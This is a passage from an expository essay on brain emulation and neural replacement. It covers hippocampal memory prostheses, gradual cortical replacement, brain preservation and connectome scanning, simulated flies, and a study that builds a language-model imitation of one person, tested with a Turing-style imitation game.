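The best-known black-box device is the hippocampal prosthesis developed by Theodore Berger and Dong Song at the University of Southern California with Robert Hampson and Sam Deadwyler at Wake Forest. As lasting memories form, signals in the hippocampus pass from an area called CA3 to another called CA1. The prosthesis records activity in CA3, predicts the activity that should follow in CA1, and stimulates CA1 in that pattern.

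Song, Harway and colleagues (2014), in *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, describe the multi-input multi-output (MIMO) model behind the device. It divides time into steps of two milliseconds. Let xₙ(t) be 1 if CA3 neuron n fires at step t and 0 otherwise. For each CA1 neuron, the model calculates

u(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(n, τ) xₙ(t − τ) + Σ k₂(n, τ₁, τ₂) xₙ(t − τ₁) xₙ(t − τ₂)

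v(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t)

and predicts that the neuron fires when v(t) reaches a threshold θ.

The sums run over all recorded CA3 neurons and over the previous two seconds. k₁ gives the effect of a single spike that arrived τ steps ago, and k₂ gives the extra effect of two spikes from the same neuron. The constant k₀ is the value of u when there is no input, a(t) is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own recent spikes, and ε(t) is random noise. This version leaves out interactions between spikes from different CA3 neurons.

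Song and colleagues tested whether the predictions contained information about a memory. Two rats pressed a lever on the left or right, waited, and then had to press the opposite one. A separate program used the real CA1 activity to identify the first lever correctly in 100% of trials for one rat and 91.3% for the other. It was correct in 91% and 87.5% of trials when it used the CA1 activity that the model had predicted from CA3. The model never received the lever's position as an input, so this information must have come from the CA3 signals.

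The model is therefore a simulation of the step from CA3 to CA1, and not an emulation.

### What the prosthesis did for patients

The first human tests involved eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted to find where their seizures began. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, recorded each patient's CA3 and CA1 neurons during a memory task and fitted the model to trials the patient got right. They later stimulated CA1 in the pattern the model predicted while the patient looked at a new image. According to Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), performance improved by 37% over baseline when patients had to pick out a simple image after a short delay, and by 35% when they had to recognise photographs up to 75 minutes later.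 These gains are relative to baseline, so a 37% gain would raise a score of 60% to about 82%.

Later results are more modest. In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022) studied 25 people from the same pool, grouped by history of head injury. Some received stimulation based on the MIMO model, some on a second model that identifies firing patterns typical of a type of image, and some on both. Patients without a head injury recognised 81.1% of images after stimulation and 70.6% without it. The figures were 80.5% and 70.6% for those with a serious injury, and 75.4% and 65.1% for those with repeated milder injuries.

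Roeder and colleagues conclude that stimulation helped patients with injuries more. Their pooled figures do not support this, since all three groups gained about ten percentage points. The advantage appears only in some smaller subgroups, and other subgroups show the opposite. Roeder and colleagues also left all images of buildings out of the analysis of the second model because stimulation had consistently made patients worse at remembering them. They justified this by saying the category was badly defined, but excluding a category where the device did harm makes the average look better.

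The most informative test of what the stimulation conveys is Roeder, She and colleagues' *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024), a follow-up to the 2018 study of the same name. They stimulated 14 patients with fixed patterns derived from each patient's own brain activity while viewing animals, buildings, plants, tools or vehicles. If a pattern encoded "animal", it should have helped the patient remember animals but not tools. Across 67 combinations of patient and category, matching patterns significantly improved memory in nine and worsened it in five, while patterns from the wrong category improved it in seven and worsened it in nine. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small, and some significant results would appear by chance in so many comparisons. Each patient had only about seven matching trials per category,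 so statistical power was roughly 10%.

The benefits were concentrated in people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of these six patients improved in at least one category, while none of the four patients with intact memory and stimulation on both sides did.

### Why it is an aid and not a replacement

Every patient in these studies still had a hippocampus, and nobody silenced it. The device stimulated CA1, so CA1's own cells still had to carry the signal to the rest of the brain. USC Viterbi's *Turning Memory Loss into a Distant Memory* (2024) quotes Song comparing the device to the repair of a broken bridge, which is fair because it could at best replace the link between two areas. It worked for only four seconds at a time, while a patient was viewing an image, and was off when the patient had to remember it. Hampson described it as a boost to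 memory and "not as a replacement for innate memory function".

Researchers have come closer to the silencing test in rats. In 2011 Berger, Hampson and colleagues suppressed the animals' hippocampal activity with a drug and found that stimulation from the model restored some of the lost performance. No one has done an equivalent study in humans, and it would be hard to justify one.

The MIMO model is also hard to build for the people who need it most, because it learns from trials that a patient remembered correctly and so needs a hippocampus that still works some of the time. A person with advanced Alzheimer's disease might not supply enough examples. According to the 2022 study, which acknowledges this problem, a true prosthesis would have to replace the codes for specific memories whatever state the brain is in. Fixed category patterns were a step in that direction, so their weak specificity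 matters.

### The prosthesis since 2024

In October 2024 USC Viterbi reported improvements of 11% to 54% among 24 volunteers tested between 2016 and 2021, and said the team planned new human studies within one to two years. *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface* (Song, 2026) is a proposal, not a trial. Song lists current limits, including recordings from few neurons and very simple tasks, and calls it an open question whether writing a complex code into the hippocampus could produce a genuine experience of remembering. He suggests testing this by stimulating the pattern for an event that never happened and asking whether the person remembers it. *From Alzheimer’s to PTSD* (Ballon, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Song estimated some patients could see meaningful improvements within five to ten years.

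A different memory implant is nearer to the clinic. Penn Today's *A 'breakthrough' to restore memory* (2026) reports that in March the US Food and Drug Administration gave Breakthrough Device designation to a system for people with traumatic brain injuries, developed by the psychologist Michael Kahana and colleagues. The designation speeds up review but is not an approval. *Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss* describes the same strategy, in which a program learns to predict when a person's memory is about to lapse and stimulates the temporal lobe at those moments. This improved memory in a double-blind study of 47 patients with temporary electrodes, and the researchers have tried a fully implantable prototype in sheep. Such a device may well become a useful treatment, but it is not a partial upload even in a small way, because it improves the conditions for the brain's own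 remembering and does not take over any part of it.

### When other tissue takes over

All of these devices imitate a circuit that someone has first recorded or understood. Another approach is to give the brain new tissue or hardware and let it move its functions there by itself.

The best evidence that functions can move comes from low-grade gliomas, brain tumours that typically grow a few millimetres a year. They often invade areas that matter for speech or movement in people who still talk and walk normally, although a stroke in the same place would cause severe disability. The neurosurgeon Hugues Duffau keeps such patients awake during surgery, applies a weak current to points on the cortex, and spares those where it interrupts speech or movement. When some patients returned for a second operation years later, points that had been essential the first time no longer were, and he could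 remove more of the tumour. In animal experiments too, removing an area in stages often does less harm than removing it all at once.

However, some of the function may have stayed inside the tumour, because glioma cells spread among healthy neurons. Damage to the long fibres that connect distant regions is also much harder to compensate for than damage to the cortex.

The neurobiologist Jean Hébert (*Replacing Aging*, 2020) wants to use this ability to replace an ageing cortex with young, living tissue, a small piece at a time, with enough time between operations for functions to move. In 2023 his laboratory and its collaborators reported putting cells from mouse embryos into cavities in the cortex of adult mice. The cells became neurons of several types, acquired a blood supply, sent fibres to appropriate regions and responded when the mouse saw something. This shows that new tissue can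 join an adult brain, but not that it can take over an ability or a memory.

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) recruited Hébert in 2024 and launched the Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT) programme in 2025 to repair cortex damaged by stroke, injury or degenerative disease. Hébert's larger ambition is to replace the cortex of healthy people to keep them young, but the programme does not depend on it.

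Hébert's plan would leave the person with an entirely biological brain. Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola proposed a digital counterpart in *Coalescing Minds* (2012). Their "exocortex" is an artificial extension of the cortex that connects to the living brain and learns from it. They assume that the whole cortex uses variations of one basic algorithm, that scientists understand it well enough to build something compatible, and that cortical areas can pass what they have learned to one another. If so, the exocortex would gradually take on the person's functions, and the mind would come to depend on it as the living brain aged and failed. Unlike nanotransfer, this gradual replacement would not involve copying the brain neuron by neuron.

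The tumour patients only partly support the third assumption, because their functions moved to living cortex that already had rich connections to the old area. An exocortex would have only the connections engineers could make. The 2024 prosthesis could stimulate at most 16 points, while the corpus callosum contains roughly 200 million fibres. The split-brain patient BT, who did so well with one centimetre of it, probably still had many millions. The first assumption is also doubtful as a guide to engineering, since the cerebellum chip could learn only because its designers had built in a rule for one task.

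### Preserved or made again?

Suppose a slow-growing tumour destroys a language area of Ruth's brain over ten years, and she still speaks as well as ever. It is natural to say that she has kept her ability to speak. Suppose instead that a stroke destroys the area overnight, and she learns to speak again over five years with a therapist. It seems more accurate to say that she lost the ability and acquired it again, even if the same tissue ends up supporting her speech in both cases.

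The two cases differ in where the information came from. While the tumour was growing, the old area was still working, and other areas could learn from its signals and from the speech it helped to produce. After the stroke, those other areas had to learn from the therapist and from whatever survived elsewhere in Ruth's brain. So a function is preserved, rather than recreated, to the extent that the new tissue or hardware gets its content from the old tissue instead of from the world. Many real cases will be a mixture, because people with a tumour also go on practising.

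For some faculties the difference hardly matters. A relearned blink protects the eye as well as the original did, and most people would be content to relearn how to ride a bicycle. Memories of events are different, because the information needed to relearn them usually isn't available outside the brain. If the tissue that stores Ruth's memory of her first day of teaching is lost before anything else has taken up the memory, a friend can tell her about the crying boy, but she will know it only as a story. Hébert's method would have to move such memories out of each piece of cortex before the surgeon removed it. The tumour cases provide little evidence about whether this happens, because surgeons test whether patients can name objects and move their hands, and much less often whether they still remember a particular afternoon from thirty years ago.

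### The perfect substitute neuron

The philosophical arguments about replacing a brain piece by piece, including the one about consciousness, start with a chip that does exactly what a neuron did. Each of the real devices fits only a small part of that description.

| Device | What it reproduces | Does it change with experience? | Was the original silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined substitute neuron | Everything one cell does to its neighbours | Yes, just as the cell would | Yes, the chip has replaced it |
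| Electronic neuron in the lobster circuit | The firing pattern of one cell | No | Partly; some tests used neurons cut off from their circuit |
| Solid-state neuron | One cell's electrical response to injected current | No | It did not join a living circuit |
| Cerebellum chip | The timing of one blink | Yes, at one synapse | Yes, under anaesthesia |
| Hippocampal prosthesis | Predicted firing at a few points in CA1 | No | No |

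The solid-state neuron comes closest to behaving like a cell, but it did not replace anything in a brain. The cerebellum chip replaced a circuit, but left out almost everything about the circuit's individual cells. None of the devices reproduces the chemical signals that neurons release, or the slow changes by which neurons form and lose connections. Because of these gaps, no existing device is a functional isomorph of the tissue it assists or replaces, though further engineering might close them.

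If engineers relied on adaptation, the result would also differ from the thought experiment, even with better chips. In the thought experiment, every neighbouring neuron receives the same signals as before, so the rest of the brain stays exactly as it would have been. With adaptation, the new part does not match the old one, and the person recovers because the neighbouring neurons change. A patient could end up with every ability intact and still have a brain that is organised differently on both sides of the border.

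## What a brain scan and simulation keep and lose

Unlike a device inside a living brain, a stand-alone copy has only what the scanner recorded and what the model's builders added. Ruth's copy, for example, could not form lasting memories because its connections were fixed. The best-known model of a fruit fly's brain has the same flaw.

To copy a brain, technicians preserve it, slice it, photograph the slices and trace each neuron through the images. Modellers then assign properties to the neurons and connections, run the resulting model on a computer and link it to a body. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides this work into two largely separate problems that must both be solved: obtaining the wiring of one particular brain and learning the rules by which neurons work.

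### Preserving the brain

Electron microscopes can show synapses only in dead, sliced tissue, and brain tissue starts to decay within minutes of losing its blood supply. Neuroscientists halt the decay with aldehydes, chemicals such as formaldehyde that bind a cell's proteins together. In 2015 Aurelia Song, now at the US company Nectome, published a method that combines aldehydes with cold storage. Technicians pump aldehydes through the blood vessels to preserve the whole brain, then add a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze that lets them cool the brain without forming ice. They add it slowly because adding it quickly would dehydrate and crush the tissue.

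In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Aurelia Song recounts how Ken Hayworth, its founder, watched a rabbit and a pig being preserved over three days and then imaged randomly chosen samples himself. He scanned them at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres, much finer than the width of a synapse, which is about 100 nanometres. Hayworth and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung traced neurons through the images and awarded the method the foundation's prizes. The rules required the pattern of connections to survive throughout a whole large brain, according to the foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*.

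That method has to start while the animal is still alive, which end-of-life laws do not allow for people. Assisted-dying laws in US states such as Oregon require terminally ill people to take the medication themselves, and preservation can begin only after death is declared. Nectome adapted its method to this delay and reported results for pigs in a March 2026 preprint, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* summarises. The team uses a blood thinner and has about twelve minutes after the heart stops to connect the pumps. The surgery on one pig took four and a half minutes, and its brain tissue appears to be traceable, meaning someone could follow each synapse back to the neurons it joins. According to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026), preservation was good with delays under about 14 minutes,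 but cells were breaking down by about 18. The company plans to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon.

Aurelia Song describes an outside check of the new method on a rat. The evaluator, Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had reason to be strict because he was deciding whether to recommend an investment in Nectome. But he had flat images of a few slices, which are weaker evidence than Hayworth's three-dimensional tracing.

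Results in people have been much worse. The best whole human brain that Aurelia Song has preserved came from a 46-year-old man who died of motor neurone disease. Fixative reached it about 90 minutes after death but missed some regions, and Hayworth judged that nobody could trace its connections. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a patient whose brain went into fixative about 20 hours after death. Synapses were still visible, but the tissue around them was full of holes.

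Poor preservation can also be hard to notice. *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion* (Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues, 2026) describes three human brains and one dog brain that looked well preserved to the eye and on medical scans. Electron microscopy showed that the cells' branches had shrunk and their membranes were distorted, probably because of the drying agents in the fixative.

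Which faculties would be impaired depends on where the damage is. If a region never received fixative, the upload would lose whatever that region did, much as happens after a stroke. The effect of mild damage spread through the whole brain is harder to predict. If each memory depends on many synapses, losing a few synapses at random might blur every memory a little instead of erasing any one.

### Slicing, imaging and tracing

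The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped in enough detail to see its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It came from the temporal cortex of a patient having epilepsy surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the images took up more than 1.4 petabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but people had corrected the tracing of only 104 cells when the data were released. Correcting each neuron took an expert more than three and a half hours. At that speed, correcting all 86 billion neurons in the brain would take about 150 million working years.

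Imaging a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes) and would need about 30,000 electron microscopes running for ten years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the same report, gives half that storage figure. Storing one byte for each point instead of two would account for the difference.

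Tracing neurons is quickly getting cheaper. Correcting the software's tracing of a fruit fly neuron took people about 11 hours in 2018 but 19 minutes a few years later, because the software made fewer mistakes. For a mouse brain, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for correction by people. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, and estimates that a human connectome, a complete map of the brain's neurons and connections, would cost around $100 billion.

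The errors that remain would not affect all faculties equally. An axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, crosses about 3.3 million slices if it runs 10 centimetres through tissue cut 30 nanometres thick. If the software lost track of it in only one slice in a million, it would follow the axon from end to end less than 4% of the time. Short local connections would mostly survive the same error rate. So an upload might perceive shapes well but struggle to name them, because naming requires signals to pass between distant regions. The split-brain patient BT managed with one centimetre of his corpus callosum, but his brain had almost six years to adjust, which a static copy could not do.

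Electron microscopy also leaves out most of the brain's chemistry. It shows the location and size of synapses, but little about their transmitters, the receptors in the receiving cell, or the ion channels that make a neuron easy or hard to excite. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, captures more of this chemistry. Researchers have used it to label about 20 proteins, but never across a whole mammalian brain at that level of detail.

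### Turning a wiring diagram into a working model

Modellers have to guess what the scan leaves out. The neuroscientist Philip Shiu and his colleagues did this for the fruit fly in 2024, using more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They treated each neuron as a leaky container of electrical charge. Its voltage V follows the rule

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I(t)

where I(t) is the input from other neurons, V₀ is the resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to it. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and starts again. The effect of neuron j on neuron i has the strength

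w = s × n × W

Here n is the number of synapses from j to i, which comes from the scan, and s is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The sign depends on the neuron's transmitter, which software had predicted from the images. W is a single number for the entire brain. Shiu and his colleagues set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a particular feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

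With only this one adjustable number, the model matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming. It also predicted that one group of taste neurons suppresses feeding. This is strong evidence that a circuit's wiring reveals a great deal about what it does.

However, the neurons in this model do nothing until something stimulates them. A living brain is active all the time, even when a person sits in a quiet room. A human upload with the same simplification might answer questions but never daydream or bring up a subject unprompted.

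Recordings of living neurons would help modellers choose better numbers, but no one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers have come closest in the larval zebrafish, at about 80% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain infeasible in humans. Ruth's modellers would have to infer how each of her neurons behaves from its shape, connections and type. They would have to use an average for anything individual about a neuron that these do not reveal.

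Computing power alone would not preserve a person's memories. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026) reports that a group at Sandia National Laboratories put the fly's connectome on Loihi, a chip that imitates networks of neurons. A Chinese team has simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses, though each minute of activity took at least 65 minutes to simulate. The team estimated the connections from medical scans that average over cubes of tissue three millimetres wide, so the model has none of any particular person's memories.

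### What counts as a minimal emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues score the internals of a brain model on seven scales, and set thresholds on some of them for a "minimal brain emulation". The last column of the table lists what a human upload would probably lose from a low score. These losses are inferences from how brains work, because no human upload exists to test.

| Scale | From lowest to highest | Does a minimal emulation need it? | What a low score would probably cost |
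|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random wiring to a complete, checked connectome | Yes, an accurate connectome | Memories, skills and habits particular to the person |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit to nearly the whole body | Yes, about the whole brain | Whatever the missing regions did |
| Cell types | One type to many, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Yes, a diversity of types | Stable activity; without proper inhibition, networks tend towards seizures |
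| Detail of each neuron | Abstract units to neurons with many compartments | Single-point neurons are enough | Unknown, perhaps fine discrimination |
| Timing | No sense of time to microseconds | Yes, the timescale on which neurons fire | Locating sounds, following speech, and learning that depends on timing |
| Plasticity | Fixed connections to connections that grow and disappear | No | New memories and skills |
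| Neuromodulation | None to several interacting chemical systems | No | Mood, motivation, and the cycle of sleep and waking |

By this standard, Ruth's copy could count as an emulation even if it could not learn and had no moods. Zanichelli and colleagues intend the standard only as a minimum for taking a model seriously, and they say that meeting it does not show that the model is accurate. But someone buying an upload could easily misunderstand the word "emulation".

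The threshold for neurons has a similar gap. The full report defines a "whole brain" model as one that includes at least 90% of the neurons. Of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain, about 69 billion are in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Fewer than one billion are elsewhere, including the thalamus, the brainstem and the amygdala, so a model could leave out all three and still meet the threshold. Yet when surgeons disconnected the cortex from the brainstem and thalamus in some children, its activity fell into a pattern like deep sleep. The summary's threshold is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, which makes such an omission harder.

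### A fly in a virtual body

The last step is to connect the model to a body. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of what it described as an uploaded fly. The fly walks towards slices of virtual banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then walks on and starts to eat. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the simulation works and acknowledges its limits.

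The brain is a version of Shiu's model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints, based on X-ray scans of a real fly. When the body touches virtual sugar or dust, the matching sensory neurons are activated and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then uses the activity of a few output neurons to steer the body for the next 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses in the next cycle. Eon Systems concedes that this cycle may be too slow for some behaviours.

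In a real fly, more than 1,000 descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, where other circuits turn them into movements. The Eon team chose a handful, such as two involved in turning and one that sets walking speed, and set by hand how strongly each affected the body. Controllers that the team had trained to imitate how real flies walk then moved the legs. The company compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without modelling the engine.

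| Behaviour or faculty | Status in Eon's fly | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Walking towards food | Present | The brain model sets speed and direction; trained controllers move the legs |
| Cleaning the antennae | Present | Dust activates touch neurons, which activate neurons that trigger grooming |
| Feeding | Present | Sugar sensors activate a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube |
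| Vision | Mostly decorative | A separate model calculates visual activity, but it barely affects behaviour |
| Escape from approaching objects | Missing | The brain model activates escape neurons, but the team has not linked them to the body |
| Learning | Missing | The connections do not change with experience |
| Hunger, arousal and readiness to mate | Missing | The model has no hormones or changing internal state |
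| Most other movements | Missing | The program reads few of the descending neurons, and the model has no nerve cord |

Eon's simulated fly would respond to a virtual banana the same way no matter how many it had already eaten, whereas a real fly responds less to sugar after a meal.

### The digital sphinx

The team's success with walking is weaker evidence about the fly's brain than it seems. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of a worm with about 300 neurons. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train an artificial network that translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the combination learned to walk. Brunton's group named it the digital sphinx and posted a preprint about two weeks after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's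 *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for using them. The trained network must have produced the walking, and a trained controller could do the same in any model that has one. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that a random network connected to the fly body in this way might also walk. Benjamin Cowley, another neuroscientist outside the project, thinks researchers should run that test as a control, replacing the real brain with a randomly connected one.

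The criticism applies less strongly to feeding and grooming. Shiu's original model had no body and no trained controllers. Activity in it passed from particular sensors to particular output neurons, and experiments on living flies largely confirmed these routes, which a random network would be unlikely to reproduce. So the fly's wiring probably explains why Eon's fly eats when it touches sugar, but not how it moves its legs.

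Shiu, who leads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. In its own account, Eon warns against taking the result as proof that structure alone can produce everything a fly does. Shiu is also one of the researchers behind the 2025 report on brain emulation, whose summary discloses that he holds shares in Eon.

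The same problem could be much harder to notice in a person. Suppose the company that uploads Ruth finds that her copy speaks haltingly, and trains a language model to turn the copy's brain activity into fluent sentences. The sentences might be excellent even if the brain model worked poorly. Engineers could test this by connecting the language model to a scrambled version of Ruth's brain model, or to a model of someone else's brain. If her friends could not tell the difference, the brain model was contributing very little.

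Researchers have continued to develop both the models and the tests. *Whole-brain connectomic graph neural networks enable whole-body locomotion control in Drosophila* (2025) uses the fly's wiring as the framework for a network that controls walking, so the question about random wiring applies there too. The map of a fly's brain and nerve cord by Bates and colleagues could supply some of the circuits that Eon's fly lacks. *A Functional Preservation Score for Auditing Connectome Operations* (November 2026) proposes a way to measure how much function survives when researchers compress or alter a connectome, and draws on recordings of activity across the worm's brain. In the Allen Institute article *How far are we from human brain simulation*, Muir (2026) suggests that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years.

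### Does the structure hold the memories?

Everything so far assumes that a preserved brain still contains its owner's memories. There is good evidence that long-term memories do not depend on constant electrical activity. In some heart operations, surgeons cool patients and stop their circulation until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients usually wake with their memories. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, from March 2026, describes a more extreme test, in which researchers cooled the hippocampus of adult mice until it became a glass in which molecules could no longer move. After rewarming, it regained nearly normal electrical activity.

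These results suggest that a brain can restart after its activity has stopped, but they do not show that a wiring diagram is enough. The surgical patients and the mouse tissue kept all their molecules, while an electron microscope records only shapes. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists ion concentrations, receptor densities and patterns of phosphorylation (small chemical tags on proteins) as parts of the brain's state. Some of these may be predictable from structure, since a larger synapse usually has more receptors, but others may not be.

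The pig work is even more limited as evidence about memory. According to Future Timeline (2026), Nectome's method did not restore any activity or memory, and the company could not have expected it to, because aldehydes kill the cells they fix. Live Science's *Jensen Huang AGI claim and major leap to reanimation after death* notes that some scientists told reporters the result was closer to high-quality embalming than to reanimation. This is a fair point about reviving the pig, but it overlooks that an uploader would want readable information from the method. Aurelia Song and Hayworth both think it overwhelmingly likely that traceable tissue contains enough information to restore a person. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, also base their case for preserving brains on the information in their structure, but call eventual revival speculative.

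A more direct test would be to train animals on one of two tasks, preserve and scan their brains, and ask researchers to identify from the scans alone which task each animal had learned. Success would show that at least one kind of memory can be read from a scan. The pig study did not attempt this.

### Why a static copy keeps only old memories

Suppose the memories are there and the scan captures them. A small example shows why a copy with fixed connections could use them but not add to them. Take four neurons, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and let each one switch to match the sign of its total input from the others. During some event the neurons are in the pattern

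A = (+1, +1, −1, −1)

In a famous model from 1982, the physicist John Hopfield had the network learn by setting the connection between neurons i and j to the product of their states:

w(i, j) = A(i) × A(j)

Neurons that were in the same state now push each other towards the same state. If a later cue recreates the event with one mistake, (+1, +1, −1, +1), the fourth neuron receives an input of −1 −1 −1 = −3 and switches off, so the network recalls A.

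A new event puts the network in the pattern B = (+1, −1, +1, −1). If the connections are fixed, the second neuron receives an input of +1 and switches on. The third then receives −3 and switches off, which returns the network to A. If the connections could change, the event would add B(i) × B(j) to each of them, and the network would keep both patterns.

A human brain is far more complicated, but new activity in Ruth's copy would likewise leave nothing behind when it faded. The copy might even tend to mistake new things for old ones, so a new colleague could keep reminding it of someone Ruth taught with in 1985.

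If every connection were fixed, the copy would be worse off than the amnesic patient H.M., who could still learn new skills. It could not learn skills or get used to a constant noise. It also could not adapt to a new body, as any upload would need to.

The simulation's memories of Ruth's life would probably stop some hours before the scan. When a synapse strengthens, calcium enters the receiving cell and enzymes attach phosphates to proteins near the synapse. The cell then moves more receptors into place, and over the following hours it makes new proteins and the synapse grows. A microscope can show the growth but not the phosphates, so even a perfect connectome might lack her memories of her last afternoon.

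Engineers could try adding a learning rule to the simulation, but an image shows how strong a connection is and not how it will change. They would have to use a rule from other brains, which might not suit the one they scanned. A wrong rule could do more damage than none, because a copy that strengthened its connections too readily could gradually overwrite the memories it was meant to preserve. Recall in a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, starts to fail when the network stores more than about 14 patterns for every 100 neurons.

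### Mood and motivation

Most synapses send a fast signal from one cell to the next. Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline also spread beyond the synapse and change how whole groups of neurons respond, for seconds or hours. Neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules, often work the same way. In the fly model's terms, a neuromodulator changes the threshold, the leak or the strength w, rather than only adding to the input I(t), so the same wiring can behave like a different circuit. Shiu's model treats the neurons that release dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory cells, so it keeps their fast excitation and loses their other effects.

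A map of a nervous system's wiring can miss how signals travel through it, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has the most thoroughly mapped nervous system of any animal. Researchers used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, in part because neurons release molecules such as neuropeptides outside their synapses. The worm has hundreds of different neuropeptides but only about 300 neurons.

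Changes in neuromodulators can alter a person's motivation before the brain has time to rewire. In 1969 the neurologist Oliver Sacks gave L-DOPA, which the brain converts to dopamine, to patients who had been almost motionless for decades after a form of encephalitis. Many began to walk and talk, some within days. They had kept these abilities but had been unable to use them.

An upload without neuromodulators might resemble those patients before treatment. It could keep all of Ruth's knowledge about teaching but have no inclination to teach. The effect would depend on how the engineers replaced the missing chemistry. If they set every neuron to its average level of excitability, the copy might be permanently calm, never excited by good news or sleepy at night. If they used the levels from when the brain was preserved, they would be copying the state of a dying person who had just taken a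 lethal dose of drugs.

Learning would suffer too, because dopamine helps determine which experiences the brain remembers. A copy with changeable connections but no dopamine system might remember the colour of a classroom wall as clearly as the day it lost its job. Some of the relevant signals come from outside the brain, such as stress hormones from the adrenal glands and hunger signals from the gut. Even a perfect emulation of Ruth's brain would lack these unless its virtual body supplied them.

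### Which losses are permanent

If the modellers left something out, a later version of the software could restore it. Tracing errors can also be corrected as long as someone keeps the images. But slicing and imaging usually destroy the tissue, so if the microscope did not record how many dopamine receptors Ruth's neurons had, nobody can go back and count them. Engineers could use typical values from other brains instead. The copy would then have working moods, but they might not match Ruth's.

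Storing two zettabytes of images would be expensive, but deleting them once software had reduced them to a list of neurons and connections would make every tracing error permanent.

The alternative is to leave the preserved brain whole until better scanners exist. Aurelia Song says that the aldehyde method keeps almost all of the brain's proteins as well as its structure, so a future microscope might recover information that today's would miss. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, note that fixed tissue in fluid can keep its shape for decades, but the antibodies researchers use to label particular molecules gradually stop binding to some of them. They developed a way of storing whole fixed brains below freezing, partly to avoid this. A brain stored in fluid for fifty years might still yield an accurate connectome, but less of the chemical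 information needed to reproduce the person's moods.

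## Rebuilding a person from records

Suppose nobody preserved Ruth's brain. She left forty years of letters, thousands of text messages, recordings of her lessons and the results of a few personality tests, and her family wants to rebuild her from these. They wouldn't have to preserve, slice and trace a brain. But the reconstruction would include nothing of her brain's structure, so it would depend entirely on how much of Ruth the records contain.

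### How to make a language model imitate one person

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can already write the way people in general write, so a builder only has to add what is particular to one person. In the simplest method, prompting, the builder puts a description of the person or an interview transcript into the model's input and tells it to answer as that person would. If the records are too long for that, a retrieval program can search them and add only the passages relevant to the current conversation. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on the person's own messages.

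*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that used prompting and retrieval to imitate the paper's lead author, a 29-year-old man. His archive held 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, about 39% of them sent by him. He also took a 120-question personality test, described his writing habits and spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the program retrieved the 50 chunks of old conversation most similar to the current chat and gave them to the model with the other material. The model was instructed to stay on topic and not to invent facts about his life. The software also paused before answering and typed at 40 words a minute, so that its speed would not reveal that it was a program.

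### Friends and strangers

The researchers tested the imitation with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. An interrogator who knows the target chats with two anonymous players, the target and an impostor, and has to say which is real. The players discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. When both players were human, interrogators identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than guessing.

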